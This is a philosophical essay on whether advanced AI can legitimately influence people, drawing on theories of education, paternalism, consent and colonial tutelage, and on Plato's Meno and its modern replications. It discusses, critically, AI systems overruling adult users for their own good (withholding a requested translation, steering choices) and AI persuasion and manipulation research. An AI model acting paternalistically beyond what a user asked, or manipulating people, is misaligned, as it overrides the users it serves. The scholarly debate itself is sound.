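# Autonomy-promoting education as a model for legitimate AI influence on people

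## The argument from education to AI influence

Autonomy-promoting education aims to make learners think and live independently. The educator, usually a parent or teacher, knows much more than the learner and holds real power over them, and uses both to bring up someone who will not need to defer. Philosophers have discussed for centuries how this can work, and some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now also use it to think about AI's influence on people. AI systems may come to know and understand far more than the people who consult them, and a common fear is that their influence would amount to control. Good upbringing and good teaching seem to show that a much more capable party can change someone's mind and leave that person more independent.

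A physics lesson shows what this looks like. Many beginners do not believe that a table pushes up on a book lying on it. They think the table is merely in the way. A teacher could announce the right answer and test for it, or could use "bridging", an approach that PBS, the American public broadcaster, describes in its material for teachers. The teacher begins with something the student already believes, that a spring pushes up on a book resting on it. The teacher then asks whether a long, springy board supported at both ends also pushes up on a book placed in the middle. A student who sees the board bend and answers yes can go on to conclude that the table, which is only a very stiff board, pushes up too.

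The teacher planned the lesson's conclusion and chose every example to reach it, but the student can still call the new belief her own. She reached it from a belief she already had, could have objected during the lesson, and can repeat the reasoning later without the teacher. A correct answer on a test would be weaker evidence that the belief is hers. In *Guided inquiry in the Science Classroom*, Minstrell and Kraus recall that Minstrell had "supposedly" taught universal gravitation to classes that did reasonably well on questions about force and distance. According to the National Academies, his students had learned what to tell their teacher but still believed that air holds things down and that without it they would float off into space.

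### Autonomy, manipulation and paternalism

Autonomy here means governing one's beliefs and choices by one's own reflection. Philosophers usually break it into two sets of conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) labels competency and authenticity. Competency covers abilities such as rational thought and self-control. Authenticity concerns whether the desires and values behind a choice belong to the person, and is much harder to define. On Harry Frankfurt's influential account, a desire is a person's own if she also wants it to be the one that moves her to act. But a skilful influencer could instil that second want along with the desire, and requiring a third want to endorse the second raises the same problem again. Some philosophers therefore ask how the person came to have the desire. Education poses a problem for all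 of these accounts, because nobody chose the upbringing that formed the standards by which they now reflect.

Nobody has time to check everything they rely on in daily life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Education* (2025), philosophers commonly respond that a person can depend heavily on what others know and still be autonomous in this sense, for instance if she takes responsibility for her beliefs and thinks carefully about which sources deserve trust. Relying on an AI system that knows more than she does is therefore not in itself a loss of autonomy. Educators also differ in how strongly they encourage autonomy. Autonomy-facilitating education teaches the skills of independent judgement and leaves learners to decide whether to live by them, while autonomy-promoting education tries to make sure that they do.

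A working definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement rather than informing it, though philosophers have not agreed on a better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews the main accounts, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each leaves out clear cases. If manipulation must be hidden, nagging does not count, though most people would call it manipulative. Trickery fits Iago, who feeds Othello false suspicions, but not peer pressure, which everyone can see. We also cannot condemn all non-rational influence, because a graphic picture of what smoking does may work through fear without obviously manipulating anyone. The physics teacher is not manipulating her students on any of these accounts, because her examples are accurate and in plain view, and students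 can disagree without penalty, except perhaps a bad mark, which is a real complication in schools.

Paternalism is interference with people for their own good. On the analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, one party acts paternalistically towards another when three conditions hold:

- the act interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy;
- the other has not consented;
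- the only motive is a belief that the act will benefit the other.

A philosophy department that makes its students take logic for their own benefit is mildly paternalistic. Either paternalism or manipulation can occur without the other. A parent who openly locks the medicine cupboard is being paternalistic without manipulating anyone, whereas a salesman who flatters a customer into a bad purchase is manipulating them, but not for their own good. Education is often paternalistic, especially with small children, but it is much more doubtful that it must also be manipulative.

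### Four kinds of asymmetry

The gap between humans and advanced AI includes at least four differences, and a party can be far ahead in one and level in another. One party may know more. It may reason better, finding and checking arguments that the other could not. It may be able to predict and steer what the other does. It may also control the surroundings in which the other learns and chooses. The table gives a rough size for each difference. These sizes are judgements, apart from some evidence on steering discussed below.

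| Asymmetry | Parent and young child | Teacher and student | Person and advanced AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Very large, closing over about twenty years | Large in the subject, small or reversed outside it | Large in most subjects at once |
| Reasoning ability | Very large at first, mostly gone by adulthood | Modest; a bright student may out-reason the teacher | Already large in many technical fields, and growing |
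| Power to predict and steer | Large, from years of living together | Moderate, from experience with earlier students | Large in text conversation, less certain elsewhere |
| Control of surroundings | Nearly complete in the early years | One classroom, some hours a day, under a school's rules | From a single chat window to much of what a person sees and hears |

The last entry covers a wide range because it depends on the device. A chatbot controls only its own replies. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) considers glasses that blend computer-generated objects into the wearer's view of the street. A sports fan might see a passer-by in his team's jersey advertising a bar a few blocks ahead, while other people on the same pavement see something else or nothing at all. Parents have comparable control over toddlers but not over adults.

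Steering is the asymmetry that researchers have measured best. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) listed reasons why AI might persuade less well than people do, including its lack of a body and the public's distrust of new technology. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems shifted people's views on policy questions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. It also found that an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity. Most, but not all, of the shift in attitudes had faded five to ten months later. AI can also persuade people of false conclusions (*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, 2026).

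Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to how much information an AI system can put into a conversation. If they are right, the power to steer people comes partly from the same knowledge gap, with information delivered very quickly, and does not depend on special insight into the individual. This is somewhat reassuring, but it also means that a system could have this power without anyone intending to build a manipulator.

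### The argument in four steps

The argument from education to AI runs like this:

1. Some educators influence learners across a large asymmetry and build the learners' autonomy by doing so.
2. Certain features of the relationship make this influence acceptable; the smallness of the gap does not.
3. An AI system could have those features.
4. Therefore a large asymmetry does not by itself rule out legitimate influence by an AI system.

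The physics lesson is good evidence that educators of this kind exist, although the only large gap it involves is in knowledge. There is also a theoretical case for the claim about features. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, which takes the good philosophy tutor as its model for AI, Koralus (2025) argues that a person can own a change of view even when someone else supplied the question that prompted it, as long as the question helps her towards a judgement that would survive further questions. On this account, it doesn't matter where the question came from or how much cleverer its source is.

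The size of the gap between teacher and student may still matter indirectly, however. The student could object at the springy board step because she could follow the reasoning there. If the gap were so wide that she could not tell a good analogy from a bad one, she would still be free to object, but that freedom would be of little use to her. So even if a small gap does not itself justify the teacher's influence, some of the features that do justify it might survive only while the gap is small enough. A defender of the argument can reply that the ability to check is then what matters, and that an AI system could break its reasoning into steps that a person, or some other trustworthy checker, can follow. Whether that can be done for very capable systems is partly an engineering question, so the comparison with education cannot settle it.

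A sceptic can also accept everything said about human teachers and still hold that influence always overrides the weaker party's judgement once the gap is large enough, and that no teacher is that far ahead of a student. Parents' influence on infants doesn't refute this, however large the gap between them, because infants have no autonomy yet to violate. By the time a student governs her own beliefs, the educator is usually ahead only in knowledge of a subject and some experience of life. Human education offers few cases, perhaps none, in which a fully autonomous adult faces someone far ahead on all four asymmetries at once, which is the case people worry about with AI. This seems to be the most serious weakness in the argument from education.

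The relationship between adults and children can also serve as a warning about AI influence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes superhuman persuasion easier to imagine by comparing it to an intelligent adult talking a child into acting against the child's own interests. Both uses of the comparison are fair, because adults can do this to children, but most parents and teachers usually do something better with the same advantage. The comparison therefore shows that the size of the gap does not settle the outcome, which is enough for the fourth step but falls well short of a reassurance.

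### The possibility claim and the permission claim

Two conclusions are easily confused here. The possibility claim is that a large asymmetry does not by itself make influence incompatible with autonomy. The much stronger permission claim is that AI systems are permitted to influence people as educators influence learners.

One sound human example is enough to establish the possibility claim, because the opposing view is that a large asymmetry *always* makes influence incompatible with autonomy. Defenders of that view have to explain away every good teacher, and a single teacher they cannot explain away refutes it. The example does not refute the narrower view that only asymmetries above some threshold are incompatible with autonomy. No number of good teachers establishes the permission claim. Similarly, one well-run operation proves that cutting a person open can be compatible with respect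 for that person, but it does not license a stranger to operate, because the stranger may lack the training, the patient's consent or any interest in the patient's recovery.

To show that AI influence is permissible, and not merely that it could be, a defender would have to show that particular AI systems have the features that justify educators' influence, and that people have adequate grounds for believing so. The defender would also have to address standing, since part of what parents and teachers may do comes with their recognised roles. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) imagines an AI teacher that tells students to hand in their homework or stop talking over one another, and suggests that students, parents and school administrators might come to feel that the students ought to obey. Even if they did, that feeling could not be what gives the AI teacher its authority,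 because a manipulator would hope to produce the same feeling.

Age also matters. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher, thought that the burden of proof falls on whoever objects to paternalism towards a child, but on the paternalist when the person is an adult of sound mind. A defence of what schools do to eight-year-olds therefore starts from a presumption in favour of paternalism, which does not apply to most of the people AI systems will influence, because they are adults.

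### How to test the precedent

An argument by precedent starts from a case that people already accept and concludes that a new case deserves the same verdict. It succeeds only if whatever justified the verdict in the old case is present in the new one. We can look for that justification by changing the old case one detail at a time and seeing when the verdict changes. If the physics teacher is a Nobel laureate, the gap in knowledge is enormous, but the lesson seems no worse provided the student can still follow each step. If the ordinary teacher earns a commission for each student who accepts the conclusion, forbids questions, or has secretly rigged the board, the lesson goes wrong even though the gap is the same as before. These variations suggest that the original lesson was acceptable because of the teacher's motives, the student's freedom to question and the honesty of the examples.

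Given a list of such features, one can ask whether an AI system could have each one, whether present systems do, and whether outsiders could tell. The last question matters because a feature that is easy to fake offers little protection.

The method cannot identify conditions that hold for every human educator, because no human case lacks them. Burtell and Woodside point out that an AI system does not tire and can generate many candidate replies and send the most persuasive. Human teachers get tired, and they mostly say the first decent thing that occurs to them. These limits may help keep teaching safe, though people rarely count them among its virtues. A teacher's reach is also limited, so mistakes affect only a few classes a year. Burtell and Woodside warn that if AI came to hold most of society's persuasive power, human beliefs could become highly correlated with those of machines. A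 feature-by-feature comparison should therefore include what human educators lack as well as what they provide.

Eight features of good education might justify the educator's influence on the learner. The learner, or someone entitled to decide for the learner, gives permission. The educator asks questions, offers reasons, arranges the surroundings so that the learner can develop, and withdraws help as the learner improves. In time the two may become equals. The educator also cares about the learner, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton appeals to this feature when he compares advanced AI and humanity to a mother and her baby. Finally, people outside the relationship can observe it and intervene when it goes wrong.

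## Why children may be shaped without their consent, and whether this extends to adults

The first feature that might justify an educator's influence is permission, yet children never give permission for their upbringing. An adult who cannot read may refuse literacy classes, but a child has to go to school. Robert Noggle observes in *Special Agents* that the relationship between parent and child would count as paternalistic oppression if it were imposed on adults. If good education doesn't require the learner's consent, perhaps influence by an AI system doesn't either, but that depends on why children are an exception.

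### Choices that are not yet the child's own

Tamar Schapiro, in *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), thinks that the fact that children choose badly cannot justify parents' authority to anyone who firmly opposes paternalism between adults. She calls this justification the proficiency argument. Plenty of adults choose badly too, and we let them. Howard Cohen, who defended equal rights for children, agreed that they make poor decisions and concluded that they should have advisers, as adults do for legal and financial matters. A person may refuse an adviser's help.

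Schapiro's own answer, the attributability argument, is that young children cannot yet make choices that are fully theirs, whether good or bad. She compares childhood with severe depression. Suppose a depressed friend decides to quit a job she normally enjoys, and you trick her into going somewhere else that day. To defend the trick, you would have to say that she is not herself at the moment, so the decision is not really hers. It would not be enough to say that quitting would be a mistake. A child, on Schapiro's view, is not *yet* herself. She has strong desires and acts on them, but she hasn't developed a settled point of view from which to accept some and reject others. A father therefore does not wrong his two-year-old by making her wear warm pyjamas on a cold night, although his wife could rightly object if he made her wear them.

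This still limits how adults may treat children. A child who cannot govern herself would be ruled by instinct if adults did not rule her, and Schapiro holds that adults have to earn their authority by doing better than instinct would. They must protect the child's interests and help her become able to govern herself, so a parent who is kind but keeps a child dependent does not meet the standard. They must also, as far as possible, give principled reasons for their rules, even when she is too young to understand the principle.

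One objection is that people deciding whether a teenager may drive ask whether he is likely to crash, not whether a crash would truly be his own act. Schapiro replies that adults can weigh such questions only because they already have the authority to grant or refuse permission, and that attributability explains this authority. Her reply works well for toddlers but is less convincing for a fifteen-year-old who can say what she values and why, and Schapiro sets aside the finer divisions within childhood. For teenagers, we may have to rely partly on proficiency, or admit that the legal age of adulthood is a rough line drawn for convenience.

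The choice between these arguments matters a great deal for AI. Suppose an AI system comes to make much better decisions about a woman's money, health and career than she does. Under the proficiency argument, this is a reason to let the system overrule her, because its judgment is now better than hers in roughly the way a parent's is better than a child's. A defender of that argument could still object, for example, that such systems make mistakes or serve their makers, but this might change. Under the attributability argument, the system has no authority over her however much better its decisions become, because her choices are as much her own as they were before it existed.

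### Keeping the child's future open

Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, started from the adult the child will become. In a passage quoted in Joseph Millum's *Foundation of Child's Right to Open Future*, he describes "rights-in-trust", which adults must save for a child until she can use them but can violate long before then. For example, cutting off a baby's legs would violate her right to walk later, even though she cannot walk yet. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), a discussion of Feinberg's position, explains that he pictured a trustee who guards these rights partly against the child herself and partly against her parents, so that she enters adult life with as many opportunities as possible.

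Philosophers often discuss this right in connection with *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school at fourteen, two years earlier than state law allowed. Feinberg thought the state should make sure that schools introduce every child to many different ways of living, rather than try to pick the best influences for the child.

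However, no upbringing can keep every option open. A child can't spend the same hours on both violin and gymnastics, and someone who met secular alternatives very early may find some religious ways of life hard to take up. Millum goes further in *No right to an open future* and denies that children have a distinctive right to an open future. In his view, the sound claims people make in the name of that right rest on children's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. Even if he is right, parents still may not cripple a child or leave her unable to read.

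Feinberg's trustee metaphor gives a reason not to extend the arrangement to adults. A trustee hands over the property when the beneficiary comes of age, and the beneficiary is then free to spend it unwisely. Adults often close off their own options, by marrying, taking religious vows or dropping out of medical school. An AI system that steered someone away from such decisions to keep her options open would be acting as trustee of rights she already holds.

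### The wager on later agreement

Parents often tell a protesting child that she will thank them one day. Gerald Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* (1972) describes parental paternalism as a "wager" that the child will eventually see the wisdom of the restrictions. Dworkin regards this as an important moral limit on parents' power. That limit depends on what the child will come to welcome, which he calls future-oriented consent.

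But parents who count on their child's later agreement also raise the person who will give it, so the upbringing itself can produce the agreement. Abdullayeva (2020), in *Educating for Autonomy*, mentions the community in B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, whose members may choose whatever they like but have learned since childhood to want only what they can have. They would all thank their educators. Later agreement is also not always necessary to justify interfering with someone. Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* points out that if we stop someone from crossing an unsafe bridge, his continued condemnation does not make it wrong to have stopped him.

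Later agreement is therefore best treated as evidence, and its weight depends on whether the child could have come to disagree. Suppose two women are both glad that their parents made them practise the piano. One has friends who gave up music, has argued with her parents about it and could stop tomorrow. The other grew up in a house where her parents punished any complaint. The first woman's gratitude is some evidence that the practice was good for her. The second woman's is weaker evidence, because it reflects the punishment more than the practice. If parents would have gained their child's later agreement whatever they did, that agreement does not show that they did well.

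Some shaping that bypasses the child's judgement still seems unavoidable. The philosopher of education R. S. Peters wrote that children must enter "the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition", because small children cannot yet act on reasons. His solution was that some habits are intelligent. For example, a child who learns to take off her shoes at the door can later see that this keeps the floor clean, and can drop the habit where the floor doesn't need to be kept clean. Abdullayeva replies that a flexible habit may still not be the child's own. That seems right, but a person who can see the purpose of a habit can at least examine it later and give it up.

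Dworkin also saw that this reasoning about children could be extended to adults. He rejects some philosophers' argument that, because many adults share children's defects in knowledge and self-control, forcing them to do what they would do if fully rational does not really oppose their will. He objects that this hides the fact that we are interfering with them. He thinks consent is the only acceptable basis for paternalism towards adults, and his first example is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his later orders. A gambler could similarly ask an AI system to block betting sites for a month and to refuse if he changes his mind.

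Most paternalism is imposed without such a request. For these cases, Dworkin asks which restrictions fully rational people would accept as a kind of insurance against their own weaknesses, such as an enforced waiting period before an irreversible decision. He places a heavy burden of proof on the authorities and requires them to use the least restrictive method available, even if it costs more. He also admits that a dispute about what rational people would accept may really be a dispute about values. An AI system that acted on its own estimate of what its user would rationally accept would face the same difficulty, and the user might have no way to check the estimate.

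### Should schools promote autonomy or only make it possible?

Similar worries arise when a state does the shaping. Brighouse (1998), in *Civic Education and Liberal Legitimacy*, argues that for a liberal state's power to be legitimate, reasonable and informed citizens must be able to consent to it, most citizens should actually consent, and their consent must be free. A state that put a "loyalty drug" in the water supply would win everyone's consent, but this would not make its power legitimate. Schools that teach children to revere the state raise a milder version of this problem. The political theorist William Galston had recommended teaching a "moralizing history" with a pantheon of heroes because he thought few people would come to support liberal institutions through rational inquiry. Brighouse objects that this misleads the people whose informed consent the state needs.

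Brighouse's remedy is autonomy-facilitating education. Children would learn to spot bad arguments, study religious and non-religious views in some detail, and hear from people who hold them. They would also learn how their country's institutions came about and what critics say about them. A woman who became a socialist because of her grandmother's stories can be autonomous without giving up socialism, but she needs to be able to test it against serious alternatives. Brighouse compares these lessons to Latin classes, which enable students to use Latin without trying to ensure that they do. He admits that facilitating autonomy is hard to separate from promoting it in a classroom, just as it is hard to teach a sport without suggesting that it is worth playing.

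Brighouse's second argument concerns the child's own good. To live well, people need a way of life that is good and that they can endorse from the inside. Some children grow up in a way of life that fails one of these tests and need a reliable way to find a better one. Brighouse thinks rational reflection is the most reliable means we have. Franklin-Hall, in *Teaching Children How to Think*, asks what counts as rational reflection. If it means judging by whatever standards are correct, the claim is true but uninformative. If it means judging by the standards in a critical thinking textbook, many religious people will deny that these are enough to show anyone how to live. Franklin-Hall instead starts from the fact that children already reason about what to believe and do. Teaching them to reason well helps them meet standards they are beginning to hold.

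Neither writer claims that the state may *make* people live autonomously. Anders Schinkel's *Compulsory Autonomy-Promoting Education* (2010) examines the arguments for requiring every school to promote autonomy and concludes that none succeeds. The table gives his main objections.

| Argument for requiring it | Schinkel's main objection |
|---|---|
| Liberal society needs autonomous citizens to survive | Nobody has produced the evidence, and few people are autonomous in the required sense now |
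| Society or individuals would do somewhat better | A modest gain does not justify such extensive interference |
| A state is legitimate only if autonomous citizens consent to it | The state would be producing the citizens who legitimate it, and would lack legitimacy while it did so |
| People cannot flourish without autonomy | Many people live well without examining their deepest values |
| Autonomy is valuable in itself | The state would be taking sides on what makes a life good, and would have to show that autonomy outweighs other values |

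The objection about flourishing is particularly strong, because it is easy to think of happy and decent people who rarely question their basic commitments. The circularity objection is weaker. Schinkel himself notes that autonomous citizens may turn against the state that educated them. A state that teaches people to criticise it is therefore not simply manufacturing support. His remaining point, that a state without legitimacy has no right to start such a programme, would count against almost anything a new state does.

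Schinkel argues against making autonomy-promoting education compulsory in all schools, but he accepts that there are good reasons to promote children's autonomy. He also leaves open that the case for compulsion might succeed with a less intellectual idea of autonomy. His argument therefore does not undermine the possibility claim, which requires only that some educators build autonomy despite a large asymmetry between them and their students. But it makes the permission claim harder to defend, because if a democratic state cannot justify imposing autonomy on other people's children, a company will struggle to justify imposing it on its customers.

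Meira Levinson, one of the philosophers Schinkel criticises, argues in *Is Autonomy Imposing Education Too Demanding?* (2004) that every child has a right to an education that develops the capacity for autonomy, and that the state has a duty to provide it. She admits that many children become autonomous in schools that seem designed to prevent it, but a duty owed to all children is not met if only the lucky ones benefit. She therefore wants all schools to be "detached", meaning open to everyone and separate from socially divisive commitments such as a particular faith. Her ideal excludes home schooling and fundamentalist schools.

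Levinson's account of autonomy is less demanding than Schinkel's criticism suggests. On her account, autonomous people need to be able to examine their values when those values conflict, but they don't do it all day, and she thinks most of us would be unhappy if we did. For example, an environmentalist may have to reconsider her values when someone plans a wind farm that would spoil her view of the sea. Levinson also concedes that it is probably impossible to assess whether schools foster autonomy, because any test would need an enormous apparatus and would encourage teachers to teach to it. This weakens the case for closing schools on the ground that they fail to foster autonomy. It also makes it hard to certify that an AI system makes its users more autonomous, because the developer would have to measure something that schools probably can't.

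### Respecting adults, promoting autonomy in children

In *Respect for Autonomy or Promotion of Autonomy*, Rosa Terlazzo proposes that policy should respect the autonomy of adults but promote that of children. Respecting someone's autonomy usually means letting her choose, while promoting it can mean getting her to do things she would not have chosen. Terlazzo notes that commitments can form "behind our backs" if we never reflect on them, and can leave us worse off than we might have been. Children can still end up better off if they learn to think critically before their commitments form, but adults cannot go back and do this. Adults also know their own deepest commitments best, so they are best placed to judge what will make their lives go well.

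This explains why a school may insist on critical thinking and an employer may not. But both of her reasons for leaving adults alone have limits. Adults sometimes rebuild their lives, for example after a religious conversion or a divorce, so it is not always too late for them to change. And an AI system that has talked with someone every day for years might become better than that person at predicting what would satisfy them. If respect for adults rested only on their superior knowledge of themselves, it would weaken as such systems improved.

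Dworkin finds two arguments against paternalism in Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). The first is that other people usually judge a person's interests worse than she does. The second is that choosing for oneself is part of being a person, so someone's way of life can be best for her because it is her own. A very capable AI system could undermine the first argument, but the second would still be a reason to respect people's choices.

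### When whole peoples were treated as children

Mill did not apply his principle to every adult. In the first chapter of *On Liberty* he excludes children, and then "for the same reason" excludes "backward" societies, in which he thought "the race itself may be considered as in its nonage". He called despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", as long as the ruler aimed to improve them and succeeded. He thought the principle of liberty did not apply until people could improve through free and equal discussion. Mill had direct experience of this kind of rule, having worked for thirty-five years for the East India Company, which governed much of India.

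The attributability argument could not have supported this exclusion, because Indian adults had settled values, argued about law and religion, and held one another responsible for their actions. Mill judged a society's institutions and from that drew a conclusion about the standing of every adult in it. He also set improvement as a condition, which the rulers themselves could declare met.

After the First World War, the victorious powers wrote a similar idea into international law. Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations (1919) covered former German colonies and Ottoman territories whose peoples were supposedly "not yet able to stand by themselves". It placed them under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations" and called their development a "sacred trust of civilisation". Feinberg later used the language of trusteeship for children, who do grow up on a known schedule, but Article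 22 set no date for the end of tutelage and no test of readiness. The governing power sent annual reports to a commission for examination, but the people under tutelage had no vote on when it ended. In practice, the governing power largely judged when they were ready, subject to a League council on which Britain and France, the largest holders of these territories, had permanent seats.

People under tutelage objected at the time. In July 1919 the Syrian General Congress protested against Article 22, arguing that Syrians were no less developed than the Bulgarians, Serbs, Greeks and Romanians had been when they became independent. The Article required the wishes of such communities to be "a principal consideration" in choosing who would govern them, but France took Damascus by force a year later. South Africa received the mandate for South West Africa, now Namibia, and stayed until 1990, long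 after the United Nations had declared the mandate over.

The colonial powers had more industrial technology and administrative resources than the people they ruled, and part of their mistake was to treat these advantages as a licence to govern. An advanced AI system really may know more and reason better than we do, as a defender of AI guidance could argue, but that alone would not justify placing adults under its tutelage. The other part of the mistake was to let a party that gained from tutelage decide who needed it and for how long. Parents cannot decide how long their authority lasts, because the law ends it at a fixed age even if they think their child is not ready. A company that decided its adult users were not ready to choose for themselves would face no such limit.

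### Adult education as the better comparison

Adults do submit to teachers, and often benefit. Someone who joins an evening class in Spanish lets the teacher choose the textbook, correct her mistakes and make her speak when she would rather not. Schapiro uses a similar case to show how authority can rest on consent. An adult student can suggest a different reading for next week, but she has agreed that the teacher decides, and the teacher keeps that right even when wrong about the reading.

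An adult student's teacher is more limited than a child's, because the adult has consented only to learn the subject she chose. The teacher may not use the lessons to change how she votes, and she can leave if they stop being worth her time. Some adult education is less voluntary. Employers require training, courts send drivers on safety courses, and some countries demand a language test for citizenship. These requirements need a separate justification, which is usually the safety of others or a role the person has chosen, and rarely the person's own need for improvement.

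To have the authority of an adult educator, an AI system would have to meet the same conditions. The user would have to ask for teaching, and accepting long terms and conditions to use a search engine would not count. She would need to know what the system was trying to teach her, and the system would have to keep to it. If an AI Spanish tutor noticed that she was lonely, it should ask before trying to help with that. She would also have to be able to stop without losing her work, her records or access to something else she needs. This last condition is easy for a stand-alone app to meet, but much harder for a system that her employer, bank and doctor all use.

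A learner cannot agree in advance to everything she will come to believe, because she doesn't yet know what that is. Ordinary students roughly solve this problem by agreeing to a subject and a method while keeping the right to quit. But if an AI system is very good at steering people, a user's decision to continue may be a product of the lessons, just as a grown child's gratitude for her upbringing may be a product of that upbringing. It would help if users set limits before they began and reconsidered them at intervals away from the system, perhaps with someone who does not use it.

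Most people who use AI have not asked to be taught. They want a letter translated or a spreadsheet fixed, and their request covers only that task. Withholding the translation so that they learn the language would be a mistake, even though it might make them more independent. Schapiro argues that respect for people's power of choice limits how we may treat them and does not entitle us to cultivate that power against their will. An AI system may therefore offer a language lesson, but an adult who only wants the translation may decline it.

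## Teaching by asking questions

An adult who wants a lesson may prefer a teacher who asks to one who tells, because a question seems to leave the answer up to her. The most famous lesson of this kind is in Plato's *Meno*, from the fourth century BC, where Socrates claims that he can lead an untaught slave boy to a truth of geometry by questions alone. The boy's owner, Meno, calls him over, and nobody asks whether he wants a lesson. Socrates uses him to show that the soul knew such truths before birth and only has to recollect them. Few philosophers now believe this, but the lesson is short enough to show what the teacher and the pupil each contribute.

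### Who finds the diagonal?

Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long. The boy works out that its area is four square feet, and that a square twice as large would have an area of eight. Socrates asks how long the sides of this larger square would be. The boy comes up with his own, incorrect answer that they would be twice as long.

Socrates draws a square with four-foot sides instead of correcting the boy, and has him count its area, which is sixteen, four times the original. The boy sees for himself that his answer fails, although Socrates supplied the figure that tests it. Socrates then gets him to agree that eight is between four and sixteen, so the side they want must be between two and four feet long. The boy tries three feet, which also fails because it gives an area of nine.

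Socrates now suggests that the boy could point to the right line if he would rather not give a number. This is a large hint, because the length is the square root of eight, about 2.83 feet, and no fraction equals it. The boy admits that he doesn't know. Socrates tells Meno that the boy is better off than before, because someone who thinks he knows has no reason to look.

Next Socrates fits four of the original squares together and draws a line across each from corner to corner, so that the four lines enclose a tilted square in the middle. The boy can't say how big it is, so Socrates divides the question into smaller ones. Each line cuts one of the four squares in half. The tilted square contains four of these halves and the original square contains two, so the tilted square has twice the original's area, which is eight. The boy points to one of its sides, and Socrates tells him that experts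 call this line the diagonal.

Meno agrees that the boy gave only his own opinions. This is true of the counting, the wrong guesses and the final step, but drawing the diagonal was Socrates' idea. The conclusion can still be the boy's own, like the physics student's, because once the diagonal is drawn he can count the halves without taking Socrates' word for anything. Socrates says that the boy's new opinions are still like a dream, and that the boy will have knowledge only after answering the same questions many times and in different forms.

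### Midwives and orators

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates, whose mother was a midwife, compares himself to one. He says he has no wisdom of his own but can help other people give birth to their ideas and then examine whether the ideas are sound. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, which proposes an AI assistant called SocrAI, prefers this picture of Socrates to the one in the *Meno*, where he relies on a doctrine of his own. The paper suggests that people will cooperate more readily with a questioner who claims no expertise except in questioning.

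Socrates's comparison of himself to a midwife does not fit the geometry lesson very well, because he knew the answer before he began, and a midwife doesn't decide what the baby will look like. A very capable AI system would often know the answer too, and could only pretend to be ignorant. But it could still test an idea after someone has produced it and say so if it fails, which is the second half of the midwife's job.

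In the *Gorgias*, Socrates gets Gorgias, a celebrated teacher of oratory, to agree that some persuasion produces knowledge and some produces only belief, which, unlike knowledge, can be false. Socrates says courtroom oratory produces only belief, because nobody could teach a large jury about such serious matters in so short a time. Gorgias boasts that he has talked patients into treatment when his brother, a doctor, could not. The treatment may have done them good, but they learned no medicine from him. Socrates later says that if a doctor and a pastry cook competed before a jury of children over who knew more about good food, the doctor would starve.

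This contrast depends on what the listener has afterwards, which the speaker's use of questions does not reliably show. An orator can ask questions, and a lecturer who asks none can still present a proof that the audience can check. *Promise, Mimicry, and Surveillance*, which discusses AI in medical education, similarly distinguishes Socratic teaching from merely asking questions and defines it as a deliberate attempt to shift intellectual agency from the teacher to the learner. A teacher can test whether this shift has happened by giving the learner a new problem and asking no further questions.

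### Repeating the lesson in Argentina

*From ancient Greece to modern education* (Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in teaching with Socrates' questions from Plato. *¿Qué podemos aprender hoy de experimentar con el diálogo socrático* (Pezzatti, Battro and colleagues) describes the same experiment more fully. The participants were 58 Argentines, 21 of them secondary school students and 37 adults. An experimenter asked each of them Socrates' fifty questions almost word for word, leaving out questions about mistakes that the participant had not made.

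The participants' answers matched the slave boy's 93.7% of the time on average. On 28 of the 50 questions, nobody's answer differed from his. When the experimenter first asked for the side of the double square, 55.2% made the same mistake as the boy, including about half of the adults, all of whom had finished secondary school.

After about fifteen minutes, the experimenter showed them a square of a different size and asked them to double it. Although they had just followed the whole argument, 57.1% of the adolescents and 32.4% of the adults failed. Participants who had followed the boy's path most closely were the least likely to succeed. People who share more of his mistakes probably know less geometry to begin with, so this does not show that the path harmed them. A blog post, *socratic method tested* (2011), points out that a single session without practice is a weak test of a teaching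 method, which is consistent with what Socrates said about repeating the questions.

The experiment had no comparison group, but a later experiment did. Goldin, Pedroncini and Sigman (2017), in *Producing or reproducing reasoning?*, turned the dialogue into a forty-minute class for 41 teenagers at a science camp in Patagonia. Another 40 teenagers, at a second camp, did a quiet activity instead. Excluding nine students who could not answer the lesson's last question, 57% of the class could then double a new square, while nobody in the other group could. If we count those nine as failures, fewer than half of the class learned the method.

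The students who did learn it also solved 63% of further problems involving diagonals, compared with 17% for classmates who had failed to double the new square and 11% for the untaught group. So the questions gave some students an idea they could apply for themselves but taught others little or nothing. The researchers note that 78% of the class would have passed a test that stopped where Plato's dialogue stops.

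A learner's agreement at every step is therefore poor evidence that she understands the conclusion for herself. If an AI tutor asked "Does that make sense?" after each explanation, many people would sincerely answer yes and still be unable to do the next problem. The Patagonian study does not show that questions work better than a plain explanation, because its comparison group had no geometry lesson.

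### How questions can steer

One could still predict most of what these participants would say from a script Plato wrote about 2,400 years ago. This makes the main objection to teaching by questions more worrying, which is that whoever chooses the questions and their order can steer the answer. Some educators accept this openly. *Resurrecting Socrates in the Age of AI* (2025), a plan for testing a Socratic AI tutor, quotes a definition of instructional dialogue in which the teacher "leads" the student to "certain answers or understandings". *Boundaries and Bridges*, which compares counselling with theories of learning, observes that the questioner keeps considerable control over the setting, the pace and what counts as a valid insight, and that supposedly nondirective methods cannot remove this imbalance.

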